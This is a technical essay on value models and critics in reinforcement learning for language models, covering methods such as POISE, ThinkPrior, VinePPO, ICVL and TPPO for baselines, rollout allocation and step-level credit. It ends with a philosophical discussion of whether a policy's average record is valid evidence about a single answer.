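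An ablation on mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B shows how much this matters. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks:

| Training method | Rollouts per query | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 25.8 |
| Probe reads the same rollout | 1 | 40.7 |
| Probe reads only the query | 1 | 47.5 |
| PPO with a full-size critic | 1 | 49.3 |
| POISE | 2 | 50.1 |

Training got worse when the probe was also given information from the attempt being evaluated. The query-only version also shows that one rollout per query can be enough. This suggests that V0.5 failed with one or two rollouts because of how it mixed them in, not because there were so few. Training with V0's prediction alone would test this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a run.

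In a larger experiment covering six subjects, POISE averaged 58.1 on 17 benchmarks, compared with 56.8 for DAPO with eight rollouts per query and 56.4 for RLOO with two. On a second model, the scores were 49.9, 48.0 and 48.3, in the same order. RLOO roughly matched DAPO even though its baseline with two rollouts is very crude, a single 0 or 1. This fits the argument for spreading rollouts over more queries.

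### Deciding how many attempts to make

A prediction can also help before any baseline exists, by showing which queries are worth attempting. In their original paper, Zhang and colleagues kept GRPO's group average as the baseline and used V0 only to divide the rollouts among queries. The utility of giving B rollouts to a query with predicted success rate p is

$$U(B, p) = B(1-p)\big[1-(1-p)^{B-1}\big]$$

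This is the expected number of wrong answers, counting only groups that also contain a correct one. For eight rollouts, it compares with the plain chance of mixed results as follows:

| Success rate | V0's utility | Chance of mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 3.8 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 5.2 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.57 |

Success rates of 0.10 and 0.90 are equally likely to produce a mixed group, but the formula gives the harder query almost five times as much value. This preference comes from a shortcut in the derivation. Zhang and colleagues start from the sum of the absolute advantages, which is 2√(k(B − k)) for k correct answers and treats hard and easy queries alike. Because the average of this sum has no simple formula, they multiply the sum by a factor that turns it into B − k, the number of wrong answers. A group with one success in eight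 then counts seven times as much as a group with one failure in eight, although the original sum is the same for both. Adding up the exact terms for at most 128 rollouts would take little compute, so the preference for hard queries is better seen as a design choice. It may be a good one, since Yang and colleagues benefited from a similar preference.

A greedy procedure assigns rollouts one at a time to whichever query gains the most utility, with a minimum of 2 and a maximum of 128 per query. The maximum matters because the formula has hardly any diminishing returns. For A's geometry query, every rollout after the third adds at least 0.75 to the utility.

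The policy prior matters for this decision, although it cancels out in a ranking of queries from easy to hard. The most useful queries have intermediate success rates, and a query in that range for a weak policy may be trivial for a strong one.

Zhang and colleagues compared V0's predictions with "lagged" estimates, the success rates from the previous pass through the data. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 in each case:

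| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH 500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, equal allocation | 41.0 | 31.9 | 85.8 | 89.3 | 54.5 |
| Lagged estimates | 44.6 | 36.0 | 87.0 | 90.9 | 55.0 |
| V0 | 50.2 | 36.6 | 89.8 | 90.4 | 56.3 |

On average, the lagged estimates scored 2.2 points higher than GRPO, and V0 scored another 2.0 points higher. So about half of V0's gain over GRPO came from uneven allocation, which doesn't require a value model. The comparison has no error bars, and V0's largest lead over the lagged estimates, 5.6 points on AIME 2024, is fewer than two of that competition's 30 problems. On MATH 500, V0 did slightly worse than the lagged estimates.

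Lagged estimates don't exist on the first pass, so *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) starts from another model's record. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, tries each query 16 times. Its success rate becomes the starting estimate for the policy, with the weight of about four observations, and the policy's own results then update it. If the small model succeeds on 4 of 16 attempts and the policy later succeeds on 4 of 8, the estimate moves from 0.25 to about 0.42.

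The method picks the queries with the highest chance of mixed results (the last column of the utility table), averaged over the uncertainty in each estimate. An estimate of 0.5 therefore scores higher when it is based on many results than on few, since a poorly known query may turn out to be always or never solved. Sha and colleagues also prove that giving every query the same starting estimate gives them all the same score, so a policy prior alone can't determine which query to try first.

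In tests that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 250 problems, with 16 runs per method, ThinkPrior cut the share of uniform groups in the first ten steps by 55% compared with the same procedure without the small model's record. Final accuracy was about the same (a difference of 0.7 points, interval −2.2 to 3.5). Combined with DAPO, ThinkPrior reached the same average accuracy on MATH500 with 10.6% fewer rollouts, over three runs. That saved about 875 rollouts per run, but the preparation took 4,000 attempts by the small model. Although each needed less compute, the preparation may be worthwhile only if several training runs share it.

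Difficulty for one model is an imperfect guide to difficulty for another. Of the 76 problems most likely to give mixed results under the policy, the small model had solved 21 either every time or never, which put them near the bottom of the initial ranking. The method gets new results only for the queries it selects, so problems wrongly ranked low can stay there. The estimates also become outdated because they pool results from all earlier checkpoints. On the small problem set, ThinkPrior's early advantage faded, and over the full run it wasted slightly more rollouts than the version that started from nothing. Sha and colleagues found that ThinkPrior still wasted fewer rollouts overall with 1,200 problems and 200 steps.

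## Which steps of a trace earned the reward?

With a single baseline per query, every step of a successful trace gets the same credit, including the mistakes. Value predictions along the trace allow credit to vary between steps.

Suppose a policy has a 0.3 chance of solving a query. It sets the problem up well, which raises the value to 0.5, then makes a slip that lowers it to 0.1. It notices and corrects the slip, which brings the value to 0.8, and finishes with the right answer, for a final value of 1. The changes are +0.2, −0.4, +0.7 and +0.2, a total of 0.7. In general,

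$$R = V_0 + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (V_{t+1} - V_t), \qquad V_T = R$$

where R is the reward and V₀ is the value before the policy has written anything. The policy and the query account for the first 0.3, through policy prior, query difficulty and fit. The steps can share only the other 0.7, which *OPPO* (2026) calls the "credit budget". If the attempt had failed, they would have shared −0.3.

The intermediate values cancel in the sum, so the equation holds even if a critic gets all of them wrong. It therefore can't show whether a critic has divided the credit correctly.

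Here are three ways to assign credit to the steps in the example:

| | Set-up | Slip | Correction | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value before the step | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Value after the step | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Reward minus starting value | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Reward minus value before the step | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Change in value | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

In this trace, only the change in value penalizes the slip. Averaged over many traces, however, the reward minus the value before the step gives the same result. After the slip, one attempt in ten succeeds and gives the slip a credit of +0.5, while the other nine fail and give it −0.5. The average is −0.4, which equals the change in value. Training on final rewards therefore also discourages slips, but with more noise. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) argues that methods without a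 critic implicitly assign credit to individual tokens because updates cancel across a batch of rollouts.

PPO can use either of the last two rows or a blend of them, set by a number called λ. At λ = 1, a step's credit is the reward minus the value before the step, so an inaccurate critic adds noise but no bias, as with any other baseline. At λ = 0, the credit is the change in value, so the critic's errors bias it. *Le Critique* (2026) advises against low λ for language models in general because of this bias.

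### Why a high value doesn't mean a good step

The value after a step depends mostly on the value before it. Policy A solves the algebra query 95% of the time, so a careless step might lower the value from 0.95 to 0.90. On geometry, a good idea might raise it from 0.25 to 0.60. If each step were rewarded with the value after it, the careless step would get 0.90 and the good idea only 0.60. This value can be used to compare alternative next steps after the same partial trace fairly, since they all start from the same value, but not steps from different traces or queries.

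The change in value can also mislead, because it depends on what the policy would otherwise have written. Suppose A writes a key equation 90% of the time, and its chance of success is 0.6 with the equation and 0.1 without it. The value beforehand is already 0.55, so writing the equation earns only 0.05, although leaving it out would lower the chance of success by 0.5. *The Cancellation Hypothesis* deals with this by comparing a token only with its alternatives. The small credit is reasonable for training, since the policy already writes the equation nearly every time, but it doesn't mean that the equation was unimportant.

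### Rewarding progress

For language models, the idea of rewarding the change in value instead of its level comes from *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024). Earlier automated process reward models used the level, and training with their rewards had improved accuracy by only 1–2% over training with rewards for the final answer.

One of their examples concerns beam search, which extends several partial traces at once and keeps only the best. A step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 can still end at a higher value than a step that raises it by 0.20, if it started from a more promising trace. Beam search by level keeps the first and may drop the second. Setlur and colleagues don't discard the level, since a promising trace is worth continuing. They score a step a after a partial trace s by

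$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s, a)$$

where Q is the chance that policy π succeeds after the step, A is the progress made by the step, and α sets the weight on progress.

They measure progress under a different policy μ, called the prover. Measuring it under π itself would add nothing in training, because the usual update already contains that credit on average, as with the slip. The prover must be neither too strong nor too weak. A very strong prover can solve the problem from anywhere, even after a step that merely restates the question, and a very weak one fails from everywhere, so under either one no step shows progress.

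A policy that makes K attempts and submits a correct one if there is any shows how this works. If π succeeds with probability Q after a step, this "best-of-K" prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K. Take two possible steps after which π succeeds 5% and 20% of the time:

| Prover | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| π itself | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
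| Best of 4 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Best of 32 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

In searches with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32. A prover can even be weaker than the policy it helps. A 27-billion-parameter model did better in search with a 9-billion-parameter prover than when it was its own prover.

On mathematics problems, searching with these scores was over 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to pick among finished answers, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. Training with progress rewards instead of outcome rewards raised accuracy by over 6% and needed about a fifth to a sixth as many samples.

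The prover's changes in value also add up to the reward minus a constant, the prover's starting value. The gains therefore come from crediting each step for its own change and not for later ones, rather than from extra information about the outcome of the whole trace. Because the credit is based on the prover's values, a step can earn it by helping the prover even if π can't use that step. The theory in *Rewarding Progress* therefore requires the prover and the policy not to disagree too much about which steps are good.

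### Critics that rank steps at chance level

All of this needs accurate values for partial traces, and early evidence suggested that PPO's critics didn't provide them. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) tested a critic for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by sampling five possible next steps after the same partial trace and estimating the value of each from 256 continuations. For most of training, the critic picked the best of the five about as often as random guessing would.

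The critics' explained variance, the standard measure, was high, between 0.7 and 0.9. It is the share of the variation in rewards that the predictions account for. But a critic can score well on this measure without distinguishing between steps, because of the same difficulty confound that affects trace scores. Suppose a critic outputs 0.95 throughout every algebra trace by policy A and 0.25 throughout every geometry trace. Its explained variance is 0.51, even though its predictions never change within a trace.

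Explained variance may still be useful as a minimum requirement. In a tool-use experiment, *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) found that assigning credit to separate segments of a trace worked better than assigning it to the whole trace only once the critic's explained variance passed about 0.60.

VinePPO replaces the critic with sampling. The current policy writes nine continuations from each step, and their success rate is the estimate of that step's value. These estimates are noisy, with a standard error of up to 0.17, but they identified the best of the five steps with high accuracy, so the steps were different enough to rank. Each round of training took up to five times as long as with PPO, but VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time on a 1.1-billion-parameter model and two thirds of the time on a 7-billion-parameter model. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most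 steps barely change the value, which suggests that a few steps earn most of the credit.

Ordinary critics haven't since become much better at identifying which steps earned the reward. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether a PPO critic's predictions for Qwen3-8B-Base moved in the right direction between points along a trace. They did so 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end. When the policy wrongly claimed in one trace that an equation had only one solution, the measured value fell by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

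A critic's value may be accurate for finished answers but slow to drop after a mistake. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) used a PPO critic's value at the last token as a measure of confidence. On AIME 2025, this measure had an AUC of 0.94 and a calibration error of 0.04. Within traces, however, the value dropped when the policy detected a contradiction, rather than at the earlier error that caused it.

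Wu and colleagues attribute the delay to the difference between a step's value and its correctness, but that can't fully explain it. If an error usually leads to a contradiction that ruins the attempt, most continuations from the error fail, so an exact value would drop at the error. If the critic's value drops only later, when the failure was already predictable, the critic has made a mistake. The evidence for such delays comes from preliminary experiments and two published examples, so it's hard to say how common they are.

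Some researchers have stopped estimating values for individual steps. *SPPO* (2026) trains a critic to predict one success rate per query and uses it as the baseline for the whole trace. On new queries, the critic's predictions correlated at 0.64 with success rates measured over 64 attempts.

### Showing the critic other attempts

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and gives the critic more information. A critic that sees only a query and a partial trace has to infer both the correct answer and how the policy is likely to continue. In-context value learning (ICVL) helps with both by adding other rollouts of the same query, with their rewards, to the critic's input.

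This is a kind of capability context that uses the policy's results on the query itself instead of on other queries. With 31 other attempts, their average reward estimates the starting value with a standard error of at most 0.09. That average already reflects the policy prior, query difficulty and fit, so they don't need to be separated. The critic can then focus on estimating what the current trace adds, for example by comparing the trace's approach with those of attempts that succeeded or failed.

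Only the critic receives the extra rollouts, so the policy doesn't depend on them after training. The critic is a language model trained to predict each trace's final reward from every point along it. Manvi and colleagues sampled 32 rollouts per query from Qwen3-1.7B on three sets of mathematics problems. The critic learned faster and reached a lower loss when given other rollouts than when given only the correct answer or no extra information. Its loss fell by about 10% each time the number of rollouts doubled.

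### What the critic may see

The most informative addition would be the rest of the current attempt, or its reward, but this would ruin the critic. Manvi and colleagues state an admissibility rule: given the current state, the extra information must be independent of the next action,

$$\mathcal{I} \perp a_t \mid s_t$$

Here 𝓘 is the extra information, s is the query plus the partial trace, and a is the next token. Under the rule, 𝓘 may include the correct answer and separate rollouts of the same query, but not the rest of the current trace, its reward, or anything else that hints at how this attempt will go.

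This is the condition from the baseline proof, applied token by token. A critic that is given the outcome of the attempt predicts the reward exactly, so the advantage is zero at every token for any λ. POISE uses a second rollout to avoid the same problem.

To test the rule, Manvi and colleagues trained three more critics with different extra information and compared their predictions, token by token, with those of the ICVL critic:

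| Extra information | Training loss | Correlation with ICVL's values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.087 | 0.569 |
| Correct answer | 0.075 | 0.704 |
| The same trace and its reward | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The critic with the lowest training loss was useless, so a low loss doesn't show that a critic is good if its input may leak the result. The comparison uses another critic as its standard, not measured success rates. The training targets are also unclear. Manvi and colleagues state that all three critics had the same targets, but a loss of exactly zero would make more sense if the critic whose input leaked the result had learned to predict the reward itself.

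### Does ICVL find the steps that matter?

A more direct test used 16 traces, with nine points in each. Manvi and colleagues sampled eight continuations from every point to estimate its true value, then measured the critics' errors:

| Part of the trace | No extra information | ICVL |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Middle third | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Last third | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Step-level credit is hardest to assign in the middle of a trace, and the error there fell by more than half. However, the ordinary critic is a weak baseline. Manvi and colleagues describe these figures as squared errors, and a critic that always predicted 0.5 would have a squared error of at most 0.25. A better baseline would be a critic that predicts the average reward of the other rollouts at every point, because comparing against it would show how much of the improvement comes from knowing the query's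 success rate.

The training results partly fill this gap. Manvi and colleagues trained the policy on 1,024 traces with PPO, using each critic at two settings of λ. The scores are percentages on AIME 2025:

| Critic | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.3 | 11.5 |
| ICVL | 16.6 | 29.3 |

The policy scored 9.5% before training and 19.0% after GRPO. With λ near 1, ICVL made no real difference. At λ = 0, where credit depends almost entirely on the critic, the ordinary critic did badly and ICVL had by far the best result. A critic that predicted only the query's success rate would have given every step the same value, so every token except the last would have received zero credit. The gain at λ = 0 is therefore good evidence that ICVL's values contain useful information about steps. It also shows that the warning against low λ depends on the quality of the critic.

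ICVL also led GRPO by 12 points on AMC 2023, 5 on MATH 500 and 2 on grade-school problems. But the comparison favors ICVL in its use of data. The 1,024 traces came from 1,024 different queries, each with a group of rollouts already sampled. At 32 per group, that is about 33,000 rollouts, in addition to those used to train the critic. Fine-tuning the policy on successful rollouts from all the earlier data gave only 13.0%, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the result.

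The selection of queries also slightly violates the admissibility rule. Manvi and colleagues kept only queries with both successes and failures in the group, so if all the other rollouts for a kept query failed, the current one must have succeeded. This should rarely matter with large groups.

The larger limitation is that the experiments cover only a single 1.7-billion-parameter model, mathematics problems and one short round of training with a fixed critic. In a longer run, the critic and the stored rollouts would gradually go out of date as the policy changed.

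### Tracking the query or tracking the steps

Two critics from October 2026 work without extra rollouts in their input. The evidence for one is mostly about how well its values follow the query, and the evidence for the other is about how well its values follow the steps.

*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the larger effort, with policies of up to 397 billion parameters. Its main improvement is to train the critic on traces from policies of different strengths. Before the 35-billion-parameter policy was trained, only 5% of its responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 62% late in training. A critic trained only on the early traces could learn that long responses fail.

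The critic's starting values followed the success rates measured in separate rollouts, and its later values also seem to depend heavily on the query. Shen and colleagues examined failed responses of more than 20,000 tokens, where the reward was −1 for failure and +1 for success. On easy queries, the average advantage stayed below −1 as the responses progressed, so the critic must still have been predicting success more often than not. On hard queries, the advantage stayed near zero. Because these responses were selected for having failed, the critic would be expected to overestimate success somewhat early on, but one that followed the steps closely should have been predicting failure well before the end.

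Explained variance supports the same conclusion. For the 35-billion-parameter policy, it was 0.67 with one rollout per query and 0.37 with a group of rollouts per query. Training with groups discarded queries that the policy always or never solved, which left less variation between queries to explain. The gap was smaller for two 1.5-billion-parameter policies.

Shen and colleagues offer two examples as evidence about individual steps. In one, the value rises when the policy lists the possible terms of a sequence and again when it identifies the right one. They don't compare changes in value with sampled continuations. The best indirect evidence that the value credits the right steps is that S3AC beat a version of GRPO by 87.3 to 85.1 on the largest policy, even though GRPO's group average already adjusts for the query. The two methods also differed in other ways, and S3AC took 27–40% more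 time per update.

TPPO is an attempt to fix the direction of the changes. Wang and colleagues start from Bayes' rule, which describes how a step changes the log-odds of success:

$$\operatorname{logit} V_{t+1} - \operatorname{logit} V_t = \log \frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t,\ \text{success})}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t,\ \text{failure})}$$

A step raises the value if it is more common in successful continuations than in failed ones. In the example at the start of this section, the slip lowers the value from 0.5 to 0.1, so it is nine times as common in failures as in successes. The TPPO critic outputs one such change per token, adds them up and converts the total into a probability. An ordinary critic predicts each value separately. Both learn only from the final reward, and TPPO's changes need not match the true ones.

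With the same policy and loss function, TPPO's critic got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time and the ordinary critic 50.7%. When Wang and colleagues counted only changes larger than one standard error, the figures were 53.9% and 51.1%. The improvement is real, but TPPO's critic is still not far above chance. These percentages weight small and large changes equally, so they might understate how well the critic detects the few steps that matter most.

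Wang and colleagues also report that TPPO got the sign of the advantage right 15 to 20 percentage points more often, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. They calculated the advantage as the reward minus the value. If the reward is 1 or 0 and the value lies strictly between them, as TPPO's does, a success always gets a positive advantage and a failure a negative one, however poor the prediction. The ordinary critic's values apparently aren't limited to that range, so it can get the sign wrong by predicting a value above 1 or below 0.

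The effect on the policy was much larger than the improvement in direction. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was as follows:

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 34.6 | 37.5 |
| SPPO, one value per query | 35.6 | 38.0 |
| TPPO | 41.6 | 45.9 |

SPPO did slightly better than PPO, so the ordinary critic's token-by-token values helped no more than a single value for the query. TPPO's lead over SPPO suggests that values along the trace can help. But these runs used λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline, and TPPO's values were closer to the measured success rates at every point tested. Its lead may come more from predicting the success rate accurately than from identifying which steps were good.

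## Is a policy's average record valid evidence about a single answer?

A critic can score well largely by predicting how often a policy solves a query, without following the steps of the attempt. Whether this is a fault depends partly on whether the policy's record is legitimate evidence. In the appendix to *V0*, Zhang and colleagues accept the record as legitimate evidence and object only to "shortcut dependency", which they contrast with "information acquisition".

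They don't define either term. In practice they rely on the residual tests, which can't distinguish the two, because even an additive model without fit passes them.

### When is a rule a shortcut?

A better definition of a shortcut comes from outside reinforcement learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. According to the paper, which rule counts as "intended" depends on the observer. For example, if every star in the training images is at the top right or bottom left, a network can't learn from those images that shape matters and position doesn't.

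One of their examples resembles the case of a policy's average. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied this kind of failure with 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions.

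The hospital's rate of pneumonia was real information, and a doctor would be right to consider it. But the classifier had learned little about pneumonia itself, so it had little basis for a prediction at a hospital whose rate it didn't know.

Unlike the classifier, V0 receives the policy's record as an input, so it has a success rate for each new policy. A value model that only output the average of the record would still be right about a new policy's overall strength, but it would fail if the queries changed. Policy A from the running example averages 0.60. If its next hundred queries were all geometry, the model would keep predicting about 0.60 while A succeeded 25% of the time. By this definition, predicting the average is a shortcut when the queries change but not when the policy changes.

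"Shortcut" therefore describes a rule and the conditions in which someone uses it, not a piece of information. Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point about texture, which is one of the attributes that define an object. A network goes wrong when it relies on texture alone and labels a cat-shaped image with elephant skin as an elephant.

The distinction between acquisition and dependency holds, but it concerns how predictions respond to changes. A value model has acquired the information in a policy's record if its prediction changes correctly both when the record is swapped and when the query is swapped. If only swapping the record changes the prediction, the model depends on the record. Low error on the original data can't establish acquisition or dependency.

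Geirhos and colleagues write that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they find a simple predictor, which also lends some support to the worry that training favors the policy average. But V0 didn't collapse to the average when trained with cross-entropy alone, so this is at most a tendency.

### The same answer from two policies

V0 makes its prediction before the policy writes an answer. Once the answer exists, its text is also evidence, and it can conflict with the policy's record.

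Suppose a weak policy solves 20% of queries and a strong one solves 80%. A verifier passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. With 1,000 answers from each policy, the results are:

| | Weak policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 200 | 800 |
| Right answers that pass | 180 | 720 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 80 | 20 |
| Share of passing answers that are right | 0.69 | 0.97 |

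Bayes' rule gives the same result in one step. A pass is nine times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one, so it multiplies the odds that the answer is right by nine. The odds rise from 0.25 to 2.25 for the weak policy and from 4 to 36 for the strong one.

Suppose a system accepts an answer only if its probability of being right is at least 0.8. It accepts a passing answer from the strong policy and rejects one from the weak policy, even if the two answers are identical.

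The case for using the record is that the probabilities are correct. A cut-off of 0.8 makes sense if a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good. Accepting the weak policy's 260 passing answers would then gain 180 and lose 320. A system that ignored the record would take that loss, because 90% of all passing answers are right and it would accept every one.

The objection is that 0.69 doesn't describe the text of the answer. A finished answer is right or wrong regardless of who wrote it, and someone who knew that both policies had written this one would have to give it a single probability. The figures 0.69 and 0.97 are frequencies in two collections of answers, so it is misleading to read them as scores for two solutions. The system also rejects 180 correct answers from the weak policy. Better writing couldn't have prevented this, because the verifier can't give any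 result better than a pass.

Knowing which policy wrote a finished answer gives only indirect evidence of whether the answer is correct, and a perfect verifier would make that evidence redundant. The value of an unfinished trace, however, depends on the policy that continues it, as in the complex-number problem.

Reporting two numbers could answer the objection. The factor of nine summarizes the evidence from the verifier's reading of the text and is the same for both policies. The probability also includes the policy's record, and we need it to decide whether to accept the answer.

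The factor is the same for both policies only because the example assumes that the verifier makes mistakes equally often on their answers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found rejection rates of 68% for a weaker model's wrong answers and 17% for a stronger model's. With those rates, and with 90% of right answers still passing, a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 2.8 for the weak policy and by less than 1.1 for the strong one. The probability would rise from 0.20 to 0.41 for the weak policy and from 0.80 to 0.81 for the strong one.

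### Which average?

The example uses one average for the policy, but a policy has many. Policy A succeeds on 60% of all queries but only 25% of geometry queries, and it has other averages for last week, for long problems and for each randomness setting. Suppose A answers a geometry query and the verifier passes the answer. The probability that the answer is right is 0.93 if we start from the overall average and 0.75 if we start from the geometry average. With a cut-off of 0.8, the system would accept the answer in the first case and reject it in the second.

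Philosophers call this the reference class problem. As Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), it arises when we can classify an event in various ways and its probability changes with the classification. He argues that versions of all the main views of probability face variants of the problem, though many regard it as a problem, often a fatal one, only for the view that probabilities are frequencies. The views he covers include subjectivism, on which probabilities are degrees of belief, so calling a value model's output a degree of belief does not obviously avoid the problem.

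A natural rule is to use the narrowest class that has enough data. For A, that favors its average on geometry over its average on all queries. But if 128 of A's 256 past results are on geometry, and only eight of those are from the current checkpoint, the standard error is about 0.04 for the average of all 128 and about 0.15 for the average of the eight. The rule doesn't settle whether it is better to use all 128 or only the eight newer results. A class can also be narrowed in more than one way, since "geometry" and "long problems" overlap without either containing the other.

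Value models select a reference class automatically. The nearest-neighbor baseline in the V0 experiments uses the 64 past queries most similar to the current one. Zhang and colleagues argue that V0 can do better, because it could infer that a policy fails at geometry even when the record contains no query close to the current one. They don't test this case separately. If V0 can do this, it has no fixed reference class, and its embeddings and adapter determine which queries count as alike.

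*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that purely statistical tools can efficiently minimize the problem across many predictions but can't solve it for an individual case. A developer who wants a value model to be reliable over 10,000 queries can check its calibration in many overlapping groups, but those checks don't show whether to use 0.93 or 0.75 as the probability for one geometry answer.

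### Bare statistics in court

Legal philosophers have argued for decades about whether a correct probability is enough to decide an individual case. They write about courts and knowledge, so the applications to policies below go beyond their claims.

Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) describes a driver, Mrs. Smith, who swerves to avoid a weaving cab at night and breaks both legs. She couldn't see the cab's color, but Red Cab operated six of every ten cabs in town that night. A civil suit requires only that her claim be more probable than not, and 0.6 meets that standard. Most people are still uneasy about making Red Cab pay. In a second case, Tice fires 95 pellets at a man and Simonson independently fires 5. One pellet kills him, and nobody can tell whose it was. The probability that Tice killed him is 0.95, yet convicting Tice of murder on that basis seems wrong.

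Thomson suggests that the case lacks individualized evidence, meaning evidence with a suitable causal connection to the alleged fact. If a witness thought the cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain that. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would explain the accident. The proportion of red cabs explains neither the witness's impression nor the accident. Individualized evidence need not make the claim more probable than good statistics would, since an eyewitness can be less reliable. But Thomson thinks that with such evidence, a jury that reaches a true verdict isn't merely lucky.

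Thomson's distinction is about causes and doesn't depend on whether the evidence is numerical. She is willing to grant the common reply that all evidence is ultimately statistical, because even a witness is reliable only some percentage of the time. Statistics can support a causal claim, as when the racial make-up of a workforce suggests that an employer intends to discriminate.

By that standard, a verifier's pass is individualized evidence if the answer being right helps cause the pass. A policy's record is harder to classify. It resembles the proportion of red cabs in Mrs. Smith's town, except that the cabs had no shared cause that made a red one more likely to swerve, whereas A's past failures at geometry may have the same cause as its next one, such as a weakness in reasoning about angles. Thomson accepts evidence that is linked to the event by a common cause. For example, if a red cab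 with a drunk driver crashed four blocks farther on, that would count against Red Cab. A record of similar failures could therefore be individualized evidence, but an average over all subjects is unlikely to be.

### Would the verdict have been different?

In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), Enoch, Spectre and Fisher compare a witness who is 70% reliable and identifies a Blue Bus with the fact that the Blue Bus Company owns 70% of the buses. The probability is the same, but courts usually accept only the witness. The paper attributes the difference to sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If another company's bus had caused the harm, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, but Blue Bus would still own 70% of the buses.

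A decision can use a policy's record and still be sensitive, as in the verifier example. If the strong policy's answer were wrong, the verifier would probably fail it, which would lower its probability of being right to 0.31, and the system would reject it. But if a policy succeeds 98% of the time, its answers still have a 0.84 probability of being right after a failed check, so the system accepts all of them. With this verifier and cut-off, the text affects the decision only for policies with averages between about 0.31 and 0.97. Below that range, the system rejects even the answers that pass.

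The system that accepts everything from the 98% policy is right slightly more often than the one that accepts only the strong policy's passing answers (98% versus 97%). Enoch and colleagues would not object to the first system on grounds of knowledge alone. They ask readers whether they would rather have their own children tried by a criminal court that convicts only when it knows the accused is guilty or by one that convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that preferring the first court would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge.

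They argue that courts should distrust bare statistics because of how relying on them affects incentives. Suppose 98% of the people at a stadium got in without paying, and John is deciding whether to buy a ticket. If the court convicts on that percentage, it will convict him whether or not he buys one, so the law gives him no reason to pay. They take this argument from Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence, which they describe as a kind of statistical evidence about one person. A policy's record is more like character evidence than like the proportion of red cabs, because it consists of the policy's own past results.

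A language model in training doesn't weigh a penalty beforehand as John does, but a similar effect can arise because updates depend on the difference in reward between good and bad answers. Suppose the reward were the full probability from the verifier example, with the record included. A passing answer would earn 0.80 more than a failing one for a policy that succeeds half the time, but only 0.15 more for a policy that succeeds 98% or 2% of the time. The record would weaken the training signal most where the result was most predictable. Subtracting the record as a baseline doesn't have this effect, because it lowers both rewards equally.

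Michael Pardo argues that safety, rather than sensitivity, is the property that matters in law. A belief is safe, roughly, if it could not easily have been wrong. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their sensitivity account against Pardo and doubt the value of safety in law.

Other philosophers defend statistical evidence. Ross (2019), in *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence*, argues against applying rules for individual inquirers to courts, which have broader aims. Ross (2021), in *Justice in epistemic gaps*, argues that courts should sometimes assign liability on statistics alone. In some lawsuits over drugs and industrial negligence, one of several companies caused the harm and no evidence shows which. Refusing to decide can then be a serious injustice to the injured person. Courts haven't been entirely consistent. In 1980 a Michigan appeals court found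 Hertz liable for damage by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo because Hertz owned 90% of such trucks.

Ross's point about the injured party applies fairly well here. A system that ignored records out of fairness to the weak policy's text would harm users, who would receive 80 wrong answers for every 180 right ones. A policy has no claim to the protections of a defendant, although a person whose work goes through the same kind of filter might.

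Enoch and colleagues also note that some uses of statistics raise no suspicion, perhaps including some decisions about how to allocate resources. Deciding how many attempts to make at a query, or which policy should try it, is a decision of this kind, made before there is any answer to misjudge.

### Predicting, comparing and crediting

Evidence is valid for a quantity if using it makes the estimate of that quantity more accurate. Whether a policy's average record is valid evidence therefore depends on which quantity we want to estimate, and different uses of a value model require estimates of different quantities.

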